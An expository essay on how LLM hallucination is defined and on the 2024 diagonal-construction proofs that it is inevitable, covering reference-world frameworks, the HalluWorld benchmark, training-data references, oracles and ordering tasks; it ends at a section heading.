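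Asking more questions reveals such luck. A state that always repeats the first option is right about "Is shark a fish or mammal?" but wrong about "Is shark a mammal or fish?". Random guesses on ten questions with two options each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being correct. An error-free state has to be right on every input, so guessing would practically never produce one. But a user who asks only one question can't tell from the reply "Fish." whether it was a guess.

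Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the real fault of language models is indifference to truth. In their account, a liar deliberately states falsehoods and someone who hallucinates is blamelessly misled by what they perceive, but both have some concern for the truth. Language models have none, they argue, because the models are designed to produce text that looks like human writing. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and call speech without concern for truth "soft bullshit", or "hard bullshit" if the speaker also tries to mislead people about what they are doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, but whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether one can attribute intentions to it, for instance because of how its makers designed it.

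Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that bullshit in this sense "need not be false". The guessed "Fish." and the wrong "Mammal." therefore share a fault, although only one is a mismatch. But every other reply in the table shares it too, including "Fish." from a model that gets the question right in any wording. The argument may be a good reason not to trust a chatbot's word, but it doesn't help anyone tell its good answers from its bad ones. It is also less clear-cut for models that developers have trained further by rewarding correct answers, because their output depends on the truth to some extent, whether or not that amounts to concern for it.

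### Slips, guesses and fabrications

Models can also answer "Mammal." for different reasons. One model may answer nearly every other wording of the question correctly, which makes the error look like a slip. Another may be guessing. A third may cite a nonexistent zoologist when asked for a source, which looks more like fabrication. All three give the same string in reply to the original question, so neither f nor an acceptable-output set can distinguish these cases. Telling them apart would require further replies or information about the training data.

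Bowen Xu's other objection, that not every error is a hallucination, also depends on what caused the error. His example of outdated knowledge is the belief that Chang'an, a former capital of China, is still the capital. Similarly, a model trained on old books that class whales as fish might reply "Fish." to a question about whales. That answer disagrees with a modern ground truth function, but in Bowen Xu's view it shouldn't count as a hallucination.

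This exception makes no difference to the 2024 proofs, because the ground truth function never changes and training data drawn from it cannot be out of date. The exception matters for real chatbots, whose training data include old books. For them, counting mismatches would not distinguish the whale from the shark.

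## Sherlock Holmes's address: choosing what counts as true

Graders of the shark question only had to decide which wordings to accept, because everyone agrees that a shark is a fish. Liu and colleagues open *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* with a case where people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the right answer. A prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by a question about where Holmes lives. The model replies, "Sherlock Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address". A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

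Under the 2024 definition, the two researchers have different ground truth functions. One returns Baker Street, based on the passage in the prompt, and the other returns the reply that Holmes is fictional, based on the real world. The definition works equally well with either and gives no reason to prefer one. Since the functions have different outputs for the same string, no model state can match both. A set of acceptable outputs could include both replies, but then a summariser that ignored its source would pass.

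There can be more than two candidates for the ground truth. If the passage gave Holmes's address as 10 Downing Street, the answer would be Downing Street according to the passage and Baker Street according to Conan Doyle's stories, while in the real world he would have no address.

### Reference world, view and policy

Liu and colleagues propose a framework that requires evaluators to state such choices. The reference world W combines possible states of the world, possible histories (such as instructions and logs) and rules about which states and histories can occur together. In practice, W may be a document, a database or a simulator. A view function V determines which part of W the model can observe. A conflict policy P determines which source takes precedence when sources disagree, for example that the document overrides general knowledge.

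The evaluator then splits the model's output y into atomic claims, which are single statements that one can check separately. C(y) is the set of these claims. Given the input x, a truth function T assigns each claim c one of three values:

`T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown}`

The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

`∃c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false`

The reply about Holmes contains two claims, and their values depend on the policy.

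| Claim | The passage overrides everything else | The real world overrides the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is a fictional character | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |

Under the first policy the reply is a hallucination because of its second claim. Under the second policy it is not.

If we check claims instead of strings, both "Fish." and "A shark is a fish." are correct answers to the shark question. The meaningless string contains no claim, so it cannot be a hallucination.

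Evaluators should not penalise a claim just because they can't check it, but labelling such claims "unknown" also lets through inventions that nobody can refute. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues classify the capital as false but the population as unknown, since no document gives a figure. A reply with only the population would therefore not be a hallucination, even though the model made up that figure too.

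The framework also covers actions. Suppose an agent is told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the page's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit and tries to do so. The page is the reference world, and under the policy an instruction cannot override what is on the page. The agent has hallucinated because its action implies that there is a Submit button, which is false.

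If the agent had understood the page correctly and clicked "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error. The 2024 definition doesn't make this distinction. If f's output is a click on "Confirm Payment", both other clicks are mismatches. The distinction helps developers because the two errors need different repairs, but it can be hard to apply. A click on "Cancel" with no explanation doesn't show whether the agent misread the button or chose badly.

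### Fixed answers as a special case

According to Liu and colleagues, comparing an output with a fixed correct answer is a special case of their framework. In this case, the reference world never changes, and the truth function only checks whether the output is in a set of correct answers. A mismatch in the 2024 sense is an example. Suppose W is the formal world of f, and every output y is treated as the single claim "y is the correct output for x". The claim is true if y = f(x) and false otherwise, so it is never unknown, and an output is a hallucination exactly when it is a mismatch.

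They argue that many situations need more than this. For instance, whether an agent can see an object may depend on whether it has picked up a lamp or opened a door. But the input can include a record of the agent's surroundings and actions. The question "Can you see the key?" then has one correct answer for each record, and a fixed function can supply it.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that works in much this way. It has 839 questions about gridworlds (simple game maps with rooms, doors, fire and floods), 350 about chess positions, and 529 about recorded sessions in which an agent did software tasks by typing commands into a Linux computer. The questions test whether a model can report what it is currently shown, remember earlier observations, predict the effects of actions, combine evidence from several places, and recognise when it lacks the information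 to answer. A program computes the correct answers for the gridworlds from the state of the game, and a chess engine computes them for the chess positions.

Of the models tested, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning did best, with wrong answers to 5.0% of the gridworld questions, 0.3% of the chess questions and 5.9% of those about Linux sessions. In the gridworlds, it got only 0.4% of the questions about what was in view wrong, but 25.3% of those about cause and effect. Longer reasoning cut GPT-5.5's chess errors from 48.3% to 0.3%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's errors on cause and effect in the gridworlds from 20.1% to 25.2%. In the Linux sessions, the reasoning models could use up to 16,384 tokens and the others only 256, which partly explains why the reasoning models did better there.

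Some gridworld levels contain notice boards or signposts that contradict what the agent has seen. The policy gives priority to the agent's own observations, so a reply that follows the sign counts as a hallucination. Under the opposite policy, the same reply would be correct. Liu and colleagues found that even strong models partly deferred to a false signpost. In one level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without it. This result doesn't depend on the policy, because the board matched the world.

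### Putting the missing facts into the prompt

The 2024 definition can handle the Holmes case as it handles the lamp. If every prompt includes the policy, such as "Answer only from the passage" or "Answer about the real world", the two researchers' prompts are different strings, and a single function can return Baker Street for one and the reply about fiction for the other. The definition can also handle the web page if the prompt contains the page's code.

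The model also has to receive this information. Definition 4 compares `h[i](s)` with `f(s)` for the same string s, so an evaluator using the definition can't withhold the policy from the model. Liu and colleagues likewise recommend telling the model which policy applies.

But some questions depend on things that are not in the prompt. Suppose someone types "What time is it?" at 9:00 and again at 9:05, with nothing else in the prompt. The string is the same, but the correct answers differ. A function has only one output for each string, so no ground truth function, computable or not, can be right both times.

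The answer's absence from the prompt is a problem because the answer varies. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse, whose name isn't in the prompt either, but f can return it because the answer is the same whenever anyone asks.

A developer can solve the time problem by adding the current time to every prompt. If a prompt doesn't include the time, f still needs an output for the question, because f is defined on every string. "I can't tell the time from here" would be a sensible choice, because it is always right. But then a model that answered "9:00" at exactly nine o'clock would disagree with f even though its answer was true.

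The framework of Liu and colleagues can handle this case because it separates the reference world, W, from the input. W can include the current time whether or not the model can see it, so "It is 9:00" becomes false at 9:05 even though the prompt has not changed. Correctness then depends on when the model answers as well as on the prompt. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli list their assumption of a deterministic ground truth function as a limitation, but they mean that it excludes probability, not questions whose answers change.

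Facts that change over time raise the same difficulty. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" was Theresa May in 2018 and Boris Johnson in 2020. Both answers were correct at the time, but they can't both belong to one formal world. Dating each question solves this for most purposes. A Wikipedia snapshot in effect dates a whole body of facts at once, and Liu and colleagues recommend versioned sources of this kind. They acknowledge that the evaluator is then judging consistency with a chosen source, not absolute truth.

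Sometimes a prompt needs to give the date of asking as well as the date in the question. Liu and colleagues mention rescission, in which a court undoes a contract and, for many purposes, treats it as if it had never existed. If someone sells a house in February and a court rescinds the sale in June, "Who owned the house on 1 March?" may have one answer in April and another in July. The prompt may also need to give the legal purpose.

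### Vague and disputed questions

Adding information to the prompt helps less when the question contains a vague word. Suppose f returns "yes" or "no" for the question "Is this man tall?", and the prompt gives his height in whole millimetres. It should surely return "no" for 1,500 and "yes" for 2,000, so there must be a height in between at which one more millimetre changes the answer. Adding the man's age and country may move this point but cannot remove it. Allowing "borderline" as a third answer creates two such points, one on each side of the borderline cases.

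Unlike the time question, the question of whether a man is tall has too many suitable ground truth functions. The cutoff could be 1,780 millimetres or 1,800, and nothing about the meaning of "tall" makes either correct. If the prompt doesn't specify a cutoff, a model that calls a man of 1,790 millimetres tall is wrong under the 1,800 cutoff but right under the 1,780 one. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a cutoff and stating it in the prompt, but the question is then no longer the one people ordinarily ask.

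Liu and colleagues would mark a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown or ambiguous, not as a hallucination. This is sensible for the claim that a man of 1,790 millimetres is tall, though someone still has to decide where "unknown" begins. Some philosophers of language suggest a related approach, supervaluationism, in which a vague statement is false only if it is false under every reasonable cutoff. Calling a man of 1,500 millimetres tall would then be an error and calling one of 1,790 tall would not, but which cutoffs are reasonable is also vague.

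Two kinds of disputed fact need different treatment. When people disagree because evidence is missing, as with whether Julius Caesar was left-handed, a correct f exists even if nobody can identify it. Evidence alone won't settle a dispute in which people use different criteria. For example, most reference works call the Nile the longest river, but some measurements favour the Amazon, partly because geographers disagree about where each river begins and ends.

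A prompt can avoid the second kind of dispute by naming an authority ("According to this encyclopaedia, ..."). Otherwise, f must return either one side's answer, such as "The Nile", or a description of the disagreement, and a model that gives the other kind of answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues accept that conflict policies may be subjective when sources disagree. They ask only that evaluators state their policy, since every benchmark has one anyway.

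### Training data as the reference

Some researchers judge a model against its training data. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factuality and assesses extrinsic hallucination against that data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as false information that, unless they state otherwise, also lacks support in the training data.

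These definitions disagree about two kinds of claim.

| Claim | Judged by truth | Judged by support in the training data | Both false and unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| True but unsupported | Correct | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| False but supported | Hallucination | Correct | Not a hallucination |
| False and unsupported | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

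The third row includes a model that repeats a common myth from its training data. The myth would mislead a user who believed it, whether or not it was in the training data. The distinction matters to a developer because the remedy for a falsehood learned accurately from the data is better data.

Ramesh and colleagues studied differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can influence the model, usually by adding random noise. They took GPT-J, a language model whose original training data ended in 2020, trained it further on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, and had it write articles from their titles. An automatic checker split these into claims and compared them with the original articles. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims passed without privacy protection, 33.8% with moderate protection and 31.6% with stricter protection. The difference between the first two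 figures was not statistically significant.

For a sample of the AI articles, graduate students also judged whether claims were true separately from whether the original article supported them. Among the articles with low automatic scores, the average truth rating was 0.18 without privacy training and 0.17 with moderate protection, while the average support rating fell from 0.19 to 0.09. Among the higher-scoring articles both ratings fell, truth from 0.51 to 0.43 and support from 0.54 to 0.32. So privacy training barely changed the low-scoring articles' score if the reference is the world, but halved it if the reference is the source article. The source article is also only part of what the model learned from, so a true claim from GPT-J's earlier training could count as unsupported even though the training data supported it.

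Checking against all the training data is rarely practical, so HalluLens generates questions from Wikipedia and assumes that the model was trained on the relevant articles. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation of what the training covered. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) goes further and treats wrong answers to these questions as unsupported by the training corpus. That doesn't follow, because an answer can contradict Wikipedia and still have support elsewhere in the corpus, for example in a forum post with the same mistake.

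In the 2024 theory, every training pair comes from f, so false but supported claims cannot arise. But the choice of reference would still change the main result. Suppose "hallucination" meant contradicting the training data seen so far. The memoriser, which stores every pair and returns 0 for any other input, would never hallucinate, because it reproduces each stored answer exactly and other inputs have no stored answer to contradict. Hallucination in this sense is avoidable, so the theorems need a ground truth that also covers inputs the model has not yet seen.

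### Who supplies the function

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli leave real-world meaning undefined, so in practice whoever builds the test or the product has to supply the ground truth for real questions. Liu and colleagues ask developers to decide whether their reference is an internal database, a set of retrieved documents or the live state of a system.

HalluWorld comes closest to having an undisputed f, at least for chess and the gridworlds, where the rules settle every answer. For the Linux sessions, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote the questions using records of file changes. It also rated how clearly the available text determined each answer, and Liu and colleagues kept only the questions with the top rating. A fixed rule then scored the replies, but the answer key still depends on GPT-5.4's judgement. This matters most for questions whose correct answer is "cannot determine". GPT-5.5 got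 23.1% of these wrong in the Linux sessions, but only 0.1% of the comparable questions in the gridworlds. Most of the gap may be because real sessions are long and messy, but some of it could come from mistakes in the key.

Ramesh and colleagues relied on Wikipedia's editors for the facts and used a small Llama model to compare claims with them. Even with an agreed source, the verdict on whether the article supported a claim depended considerably on who read it. Agreement among the human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.57 and 0.73 for the two models' texts. Agreement between the automatic checker and the humans was only 0.23 to 0.49.

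The 2024 theorems state only that a suitable function f exists, so nobody has to supply it. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli then argue that the formal world is part of the real world, so the result holds there too. This step would need only one real task with settled answers that every model must fail at, not a truth function for every English question. Such a task could include the question about Holmes only after someone had chosen a policy on what counts as true, and it could include "What time is it?" only if the prompt gave the time.

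## A truth function built to contradict every model in a list

To prove that hallucination is inevitable, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli build a ground truth function f from the models themselves, unlike the earlier examples, which came from zoology, a document or the rules of chess. They run each model on some string and define f to return a different answer on that string. This is a *diagonal construction*, a method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain all the real numbers.

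### Numbering the states

By Theorem 1, for any computably enumerable set of models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, there is a single computable f such that every state of every model differs from f on at least one input.

Each model has infinitely many states, so a program that listed all the states of h₀ first would never get to h₁. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli avoid this with a pairing formula, also from Cantor, which gives model i after j examples the number

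`k = (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j`

The untrained h₀ is state 0. The untrained h₁ is state 1, and h₀ after one example is state 2. The untrained h₂ is state 3, h₁ after one example is state 4, and h₀ after two is state 5. Continuing this pattern gives every state exactly one number and uses every number.

### Filling in the table

The strings here are those made of the letters a and b, numbered as before, with a as string 0. The first three models on the list are simple ones:

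- h₀ is the memoriser again, except that it returns a instead of 0 for inputs it has not stored.
- h₁ is a repeater. It returns the output of its latest training example, whatever the input, and returns b before it has any examples.
- h₂ reverses its input and ignores its training.

For string k, let f return the string that follows state k's output in the list.

| State | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
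|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: memoriser, untrained | **a** | a | a | a | a | a |
| 1: repeater, untrained | b | **b** | b | b | b | b |
| 2: memoriser, one example | b | a | **a** | a | a | a |
| 3: reverser, untrained | a | b | aa | **ba** | ab | bb |
| 4: repeater, one example | b | b | b | b | **b** | b |
| 5: memoriser, two examples | b | aa | a | a | a | **a** |
| f | b | aa | b | bb | aa | b |

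The construction uses only the outputs in bold. State 0 returns a for the string a, so f returns b. State 3 returns ba for ab, so f returns bb. State k is always wrong about string k, though it may agree with f on other strings by chance, as state 1 does on a, aa and bb.

A program can compute f, which completes the proof of Theorem 1. Given string k, the program finds the model and the number of examples assigned to k, trains the model on that many examples, runs it on the string, and returns the string that follows the model's output in the list. Every step finishes, because all the states are total computable functions and Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli assume that a program can produce any state from the model and its examples.

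### Why the construction is not circular

The training examples come from f, and f depends on what the models return after training. This apparent circularity, which the 2024 paper does not discuss, is harmless because the first term of the pairing formula is never negative, so j is never greater than k. State k has received examples only for strings 0 to j − 1, which all come before string k, so the program has already fixed their values of f when it needs state k. For instance, state 5 is the memoriser after two examples, and its training uses only f(a) and f(b), which the program fixed at steps 0 and 1.

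For the same reason, the construction never tests a state on a string from its training data. If it did, the proof would fail for the memoriser, which would return the stored value of f and so agree with f on that string.

This argument assumes that the examples arrive in the order of the list. If bb were among the memoriser's first two examples, state 5 would have stored f(bb). To remove the assumption, we can use a list that Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli construct for another theorem. It contains every possible finite training set, including those with wrong answers. Pairing every model with every training set gives a longer list of states, none of which depends on f. The diagonal function for this longer list contradicts each model after any finite training, in any order.

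### Infinitely many errors

One mismatch per state could seem negligible, so Theorem 2 proves the stronger result that every state is wrong on infinitely many inputs. For string k, f now has to differ from every output of states 0 to k. A simple rule is to return the first string in the list that none of these states returns. On aa, states 0, 1 and 2 return a, b and a, so f returns aa. Under the earlier rule, f(aa) was b, which matched state 1's output.

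The definition is still not circular, since none of these states has received more than k examples. State 5 is now wrong about string 5 and every later string, so it is right about at most five. In general, state k is right about at most k strings, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem's "infinitely many" errors.

This rule needs many possible outputs. If f could return only "yes" or "no", it would have no value left for a string on which two states disagreed. Two outputs are enough if f contradicts only one state per string, taking state 0 first, then states 0 and 1, then 0, 1 and 2, and so on. f then contradicts every state infinitely often.

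Mohsin and colleagues seem to want a schedule like this in their 2025 version of the proof, which needs only two outputs. They choose the model to contradict on string k with the formula k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the formula picks each model only once. Their theorem is true, but their proof guarantees only one error per model rather than infinitely many.

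### One model at a time

Theorem 3 applies the construction to a single computable model h. The list then contains only the states of h, and for string j, f(s) is the string that follows the output of `h[j]`.

After j examples, the memoriser has never received string j, so it returns a, and f returns b. This happens at every step, so the function built to contradict the memoriser returns b for every input. Another model that always answers b would make no errors on this function, even without training.

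A different f contradicts the repeater. The repeater's untrained state returns b for the first string, so f returns aa. The repeater then returns aa for the second string, so f returns ab, and so on for each later string. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge in a footnote that the f in Theorem 3 differs from model to model.

### The function comes after the models

The theorems are easy to confuse with stronger claims that use the same words in a different order. In this table, f defeats a model if the model is a hallucinating model with respect to f.

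| Claim | True? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For each computable model, some computable f defeats it | Yes | Theorem 3 |
| For each computably enumerable set of models, some computable f defeats them all | Yes | Theorem 1 |
| Some computable f defeats every computable model | No | Some program computes f |
| Some f defeats every computable model | Yes | Suzuki and colleagues, Theorem 8 |

The third claim fails because a program that computes f can itself serve as a model. Training doesn't change its output, and it makes no errors from the start. So for any computable task, some model never hallucinates on it, though possibly nobody knows how to find that model.

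We cannot prove the third claim by applying Theorem 1 to a list of every computable model, because no program can produce that list. If one could, the diagonal construction would yield a computable f missing from it. A program can list all programs, but some of them run forever on some inputs, and the construction would get stuck waiting for their outputs. The computable models are countable, so a numbering of them exists, but no program can generate it.

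Two restatements from 2025 overlook the difference between a countable set and a set that a program can list. Mohsin and colleagues reason that all computable models can be numbered because they are countable, then call the numbering computable. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025) also make an "exhaustive, ordered list" of all models and claim that the resulting truth function is computable. The 2024 proof needs neither step because it starts from a set that some program can list.

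Suzuki and colleagues number all computable models and define a function f that contradicts each of them. For string i, f returns the first string that differs from the outputs of the first i models. This is the method of Theorem 2, and every computable model is again wrong on infinitely many inputs. They don't claim that f is computable, and it cannot be, since it would then be one of the models on the list and would have to differ from itself. They call their Theorem 8 technically stronger than the 2024 theorems because one function contradicts every computable model. Theorem 8 is also weaker in one respect, because Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's functions are all computable.

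Suzuki and colleagues also remark that learning would be possible if we knew that the ground truth was computable. This does not contradict Theorem 3, because they allow training procedures that no program could carry out. Such a procedure could use the numbering of all total computable functions and always propose the first one that fits the examples so far. Each wrong function ahead of f would be ruled out once an example contradicted it, so the procedure would reach f after finitely many examples. Theorem 3 therefore requires the training to be computable as well as the finished model, and real training meets this condition.

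### From the formal world to the real one

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real models because "the formal world is a part of the real world". This is right in a narrow sense, since computable functions are a legitimate subject for questions, and one can even write a real question in the spirit of Theorem 3. Suppose a program P sends a chatbot the question "What will program P print?" and then prints something other than the chatbot's reply. If the chatbot has fixed weights and deterministic decoding, anyone who asks it the same question will get a wrong prediction or none.

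Hardly anyone would ask a chatbot to "Generate a sentence you cannot generate" except to make it fail. Mohsin and colleagues list this among the requests they think users naturally make of language models. Another of their examples, whether a loop in some code will end, does seem like something users would naturally ask. The theorems prove that a truth function contradicting every listed model exists, but they don't show that the questions it answers matter to anyone.

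The function can also contradict answers that are true in the ordinary sense. Suppose the shark question is string k and state k answers "Fish." The f of Theorem 1 then returns the next string in the list, perhaps "Fish" with different punctuation, so the correct answer counts as a mismatch.

The construction also works when a question has several correct answers. In the version by Shi and colleagues, every output is correct for a given input except the one the model considers most probable. The only wrong answer to the shark question could then be "Fish." They prove that a model that samples its replies will give a wrong one with probability at least 1 divided by the number of possible outputs. For ten-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000, that minimum is about 10^−47.

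The proofs also use nothing specific to language models. They apply to the memoriser, to a spam filter that learns from examples, and to people if human learning is computable. Bowen Xu accepts that a model can always be wrong in an "adversarial world", but he doesn't think such errors should count as hallucination. He points out that people can't solve the unsolvable problems in such arguments either. Since the theorems apply to every computable learner, they cannot explain why chatbots invent court cases, or why one chatbot does so more often than another.

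Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also argue that their result extends to real systems, because the models in their theory have unlimited error-free training data and real models, which are weaker, should do no better. This argument holds for the particular f that defeats the idealised model, but not for other tasks. Real models also have one advantage over the idealised ones, which is that they can learn from a textbook that states a rule, while the training procedure in the theory supplies only examples of it.

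The best defense of "Hallucination is Inevitable" is that its claim concerns models "used as general problem solvers". Theorem 3 shows that no fixed training procedure can produce an error-free state for every computable ground truth function. It would therefore refute a company's claim that its model could learn every computable task perfectly from examples.

Few users need anything so general. Someone building a system to answer questions about train times has one ground truth function in mind, and the theorem doesn't rule out a model that matches it. A chatbot may handle thousands of tasks, but the prompt usually describes the task, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess it from examples. A single function can then cover all the tasks, as in the Holmes case. Whether a model can match that function depends on the tasks it covers, for instance on whether some take too long to compute.

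Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli extend their reply to cover models that sometimes output "I don't know". Once such a model answers a question from outside its training data, the diagonal construction can contradict that answer, no matter how often the model abstains on other questions. The model then hallucinates in "some formal world", which again need not be the one its users care about.

### Checking one's own answers

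Corollary 1 is that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating. A model that could do so would have an error-free state for every computable f, which contradicts Theorem 3. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli apply this result to chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and to prompting a model to verify its work.

The corollary holds because the model and its checking procedure together form one computable model. Suppose the memoriser is given a step that checks its stored outputs before it returns the string a for an unknown string. If the stored outputs are all the same, it returns that output instead. The function built to contradict the original memoriser returns b for every string, and the improved version learns it after one example. But the improved version is contradicted by another function, which returns aa for the string b and b for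 every other string.

Checking has thus removed every error on one function, although no method of checking can do so on all of them. The corollary still allows a real model to correct a wrong date or a faulty sum when it reviews its answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli consider such prompting effective for some tasks, because it can steer a model towards an easier method. They give the example of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A naive recursive program takes exponential time to compute it, while one that saves its intermediate results takes linear time.

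The theorem also applies when a second model is added as a checker, because the pair is itself one computable model. Mohsin and colleagues reach the same conclusion but argue that the second model is itself subject to their Theorem 1. That reason is not enough on its own, because the checker might fail only on functions that the first model gets right, so the argument has to treat the two as a single system. Bowen Xu makes the more practical objection that a trained detector also has to generalise to new cases, so the possibility of error moves from the model to the detector.

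*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related 2024 argument in which Banerjee and colleagues reduce the detection of one's own hallucinations to the halting problem (whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. In the formal world of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, however, anyone who has a program for f can detect every mismatch by comparing answers. The model could do the same if it had f.

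### Tools, retrieval and oracles

Many chatbots now use calculators, run code or retrieve documents before they answer. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argue that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to such systems because they receive information about f from sources other than training examples. This argument exempts some tools that it shouldn't.

A calculator works the same way whatever f is, so a model with a calculator is a larger computable model, and the diagonal construction produces an f that contradicts it. The same is true of a fixed encyclopaedia or a fixed set of programmed rules. These tools may make the model right about arithmetic or geography, but the theorem still applies to it.

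A database of correct values of f is different because its contents depend on f. But a finite database doesn't prevent the contradiction. If it covers the first million strings, the construction can choose f's values on those strings freely and contradict the model on later strings.

The system escapes the theorem if it can look up f(s) for any string s while answering, whichever function f is. To set the value of f for string k, the construction has to run the system on k, but the system then looks up that same value, which doesn't exist yet. The original proof avoided this circularity, which is unavoidable here. A finite program for f would also let the model escape, because the model could run it on any input, whereas no finite number of examples would be enough.

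Shi and colleagues present this escape as a theorem about retrieval. They treat the database as an oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers every question about some function, even one that no program could compute. Their oracle returns the correct value of the ground truth function, so a model that copies its answers is never wrong. The theorem is true, but it follows trivially from assuming that the database can supply every correct answer.

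The other half of their theorem is that every model without the oracle fails on the same truth function. Their proof defines the oracle's answer on one input to contradict a given model's output. This gives each model its own oracle, so the quantifiers are again in the wrong order. The function in Theorem 8 would repair the proof, since every computable model fails on it.

Real retrieval is much less reliable than an oracle. Shi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small language model, on invented scientific facts, such as an element called Aurorium being a superconductor at room temperature. With retrieval, it answered about 98.6% of 1,000 queries correctly, but it scored 76.5% in a robustness test with 15% noise in the data. The database made the model far more useful, but the system still made errors on facts written for the test, so it did not achieve what Shi and colleagues call an "absolute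 escape".

A perfect oracle for one function does not settle other questions. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) studies systems that may answer "yes", answer "no" or abstain. In one example, no computable system can answer "yes" to every statement that a standard set of axioms for arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement the axioms can refute, even if it may respond in any way to the remaining statements. To avoid wrong answers, a computable system therefore has to abstain on some statements that the axioms settle.

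An oracle for the halting problem would remove this obstacle. But Imamura shows that for systems with that oracle there is a new pair of sets with the same property, and that the same is true for every stronger oracle in the standard hierarchy. The diagonal construction behaves the same way, because if f may also use the oracle, it can contradict any model that uses it. Imamura distinguishes his results from the 2024 theorems, in which some program always computes the truth.

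### Later summaries of the result

Short summaries often lose the order in which the model and the function are introduced. Cossio keeps this order, writing that for any individual computable model there exists an f on which all its states hallucinate. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) instead states that no computable model can perfectly reproduce "another arbitrary computable ground-truth function". This is Theorem 3 if "arbitrary" means that one model must reproduce all such functions, but it is false if it means that, whichever function is picked, no model can reproduce it, as the model that always answers b shows.

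*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) correctly states that no model can handle all computable functions, but adds that there will always be inputs on which a model "diverges from the target", as if this held for every target. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* omits the function's dependence on the model. It summarizes the result as showing that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, and says that, "if correct", this means developers should aim to manage and disclose hallucination instead of eliminating it.

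Cossio draws much the same practical conclusion, which may be good advice for chatbots that answer questions on every subject, but Theorem 3 is a poor reason for it. A developer whose system has one fixed task would need to know whether a model can match that task's ground truth function, but the theorem concerns a function chosen to make the model fail. Suzuki and colleagues cite a journalist's 2025 article that restates the result as the claim that hallucinations "can't be stopped".

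## Ordering items from examples: what can and cannot be learned

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli also apply the diagonal construction to the task of ordering items. Their examples include film rankings, the chronology of events and alphabetical order. A model learns how some items compare and then has to compare new ones. They prove in Theorem 4 that for every computable model there is a computable order that the model gets wrong at every stage of training.

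### Two stages of Theorem 4

Suppose the items are people in a queue, and the questions have the form "Is Ben ahead of Ana?". Two new people arrive at each stage. We ask the model which of them is ahead, then place both at the back of the queue in the order that makes its answer wrong. Before the next stage, we train the model on every comparison between the people placed so far.

| Stage | Question | Model's answer | Queue after the stage |
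|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is Ben ahead of Ana? | Yes | Ana, Ben |
| 1 | Is Dev ahead of Cleo? | No | Ana, Ben, Dev, Cleo |

By stage 1, the model has received the answers to four questions, two comparing Ana with Ben and two trivial ones comparing each person with themselves. By stage n, it has received 4n² answers, but they don't determine the answer to the next question. For example, after stage 1, the answers about Ana and Ben fit the queue Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev just as well as Ana, Ben, Dev, Cleo. Even a model that had worked out that newcomers always join at the back could only guess whether Cleo or Dev was in front.

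The model errs in Theorem 4 because it guesses at a fact that its data don't determine, and the construction then sets that fact to contradict the guess. The error is therefore not a failure of reasoning. If a coin toss set the fact instead, any model that answered yes or no would be right about half the time in the long run. Replying "unknown" doesn't help, because that also counts as a mismatch with the ground truth.

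The order is computable because a program can compare any two people by repeating the construction until both have joined the queue. The order also depends on the model used to construct it. For example, a model that answers "no" to every new question produces the queue Ben, Ana, Dev, Cleo and so on, but a model that always answers "yes" would get all of those questions right.

Theorem D1 concerns the order as a whole. An order can resemble the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., which have a first item, or the integers, which continue endlessly in both directions. At each stage, the model must output which kind of order it is learning. If it outputs "natural numbers", we put one new item before all the others and one after them. If it outputs "integers", we put both new items after the others. If the model outputs "natural numbers" infinitely often, the resulting order has no first item, so each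 of those outputs is wrong. If it does so only finitely often, the order has a first item, so every output after some point is wrong. In both cases, the model makes infinitely many errors.

### Settling on an answer

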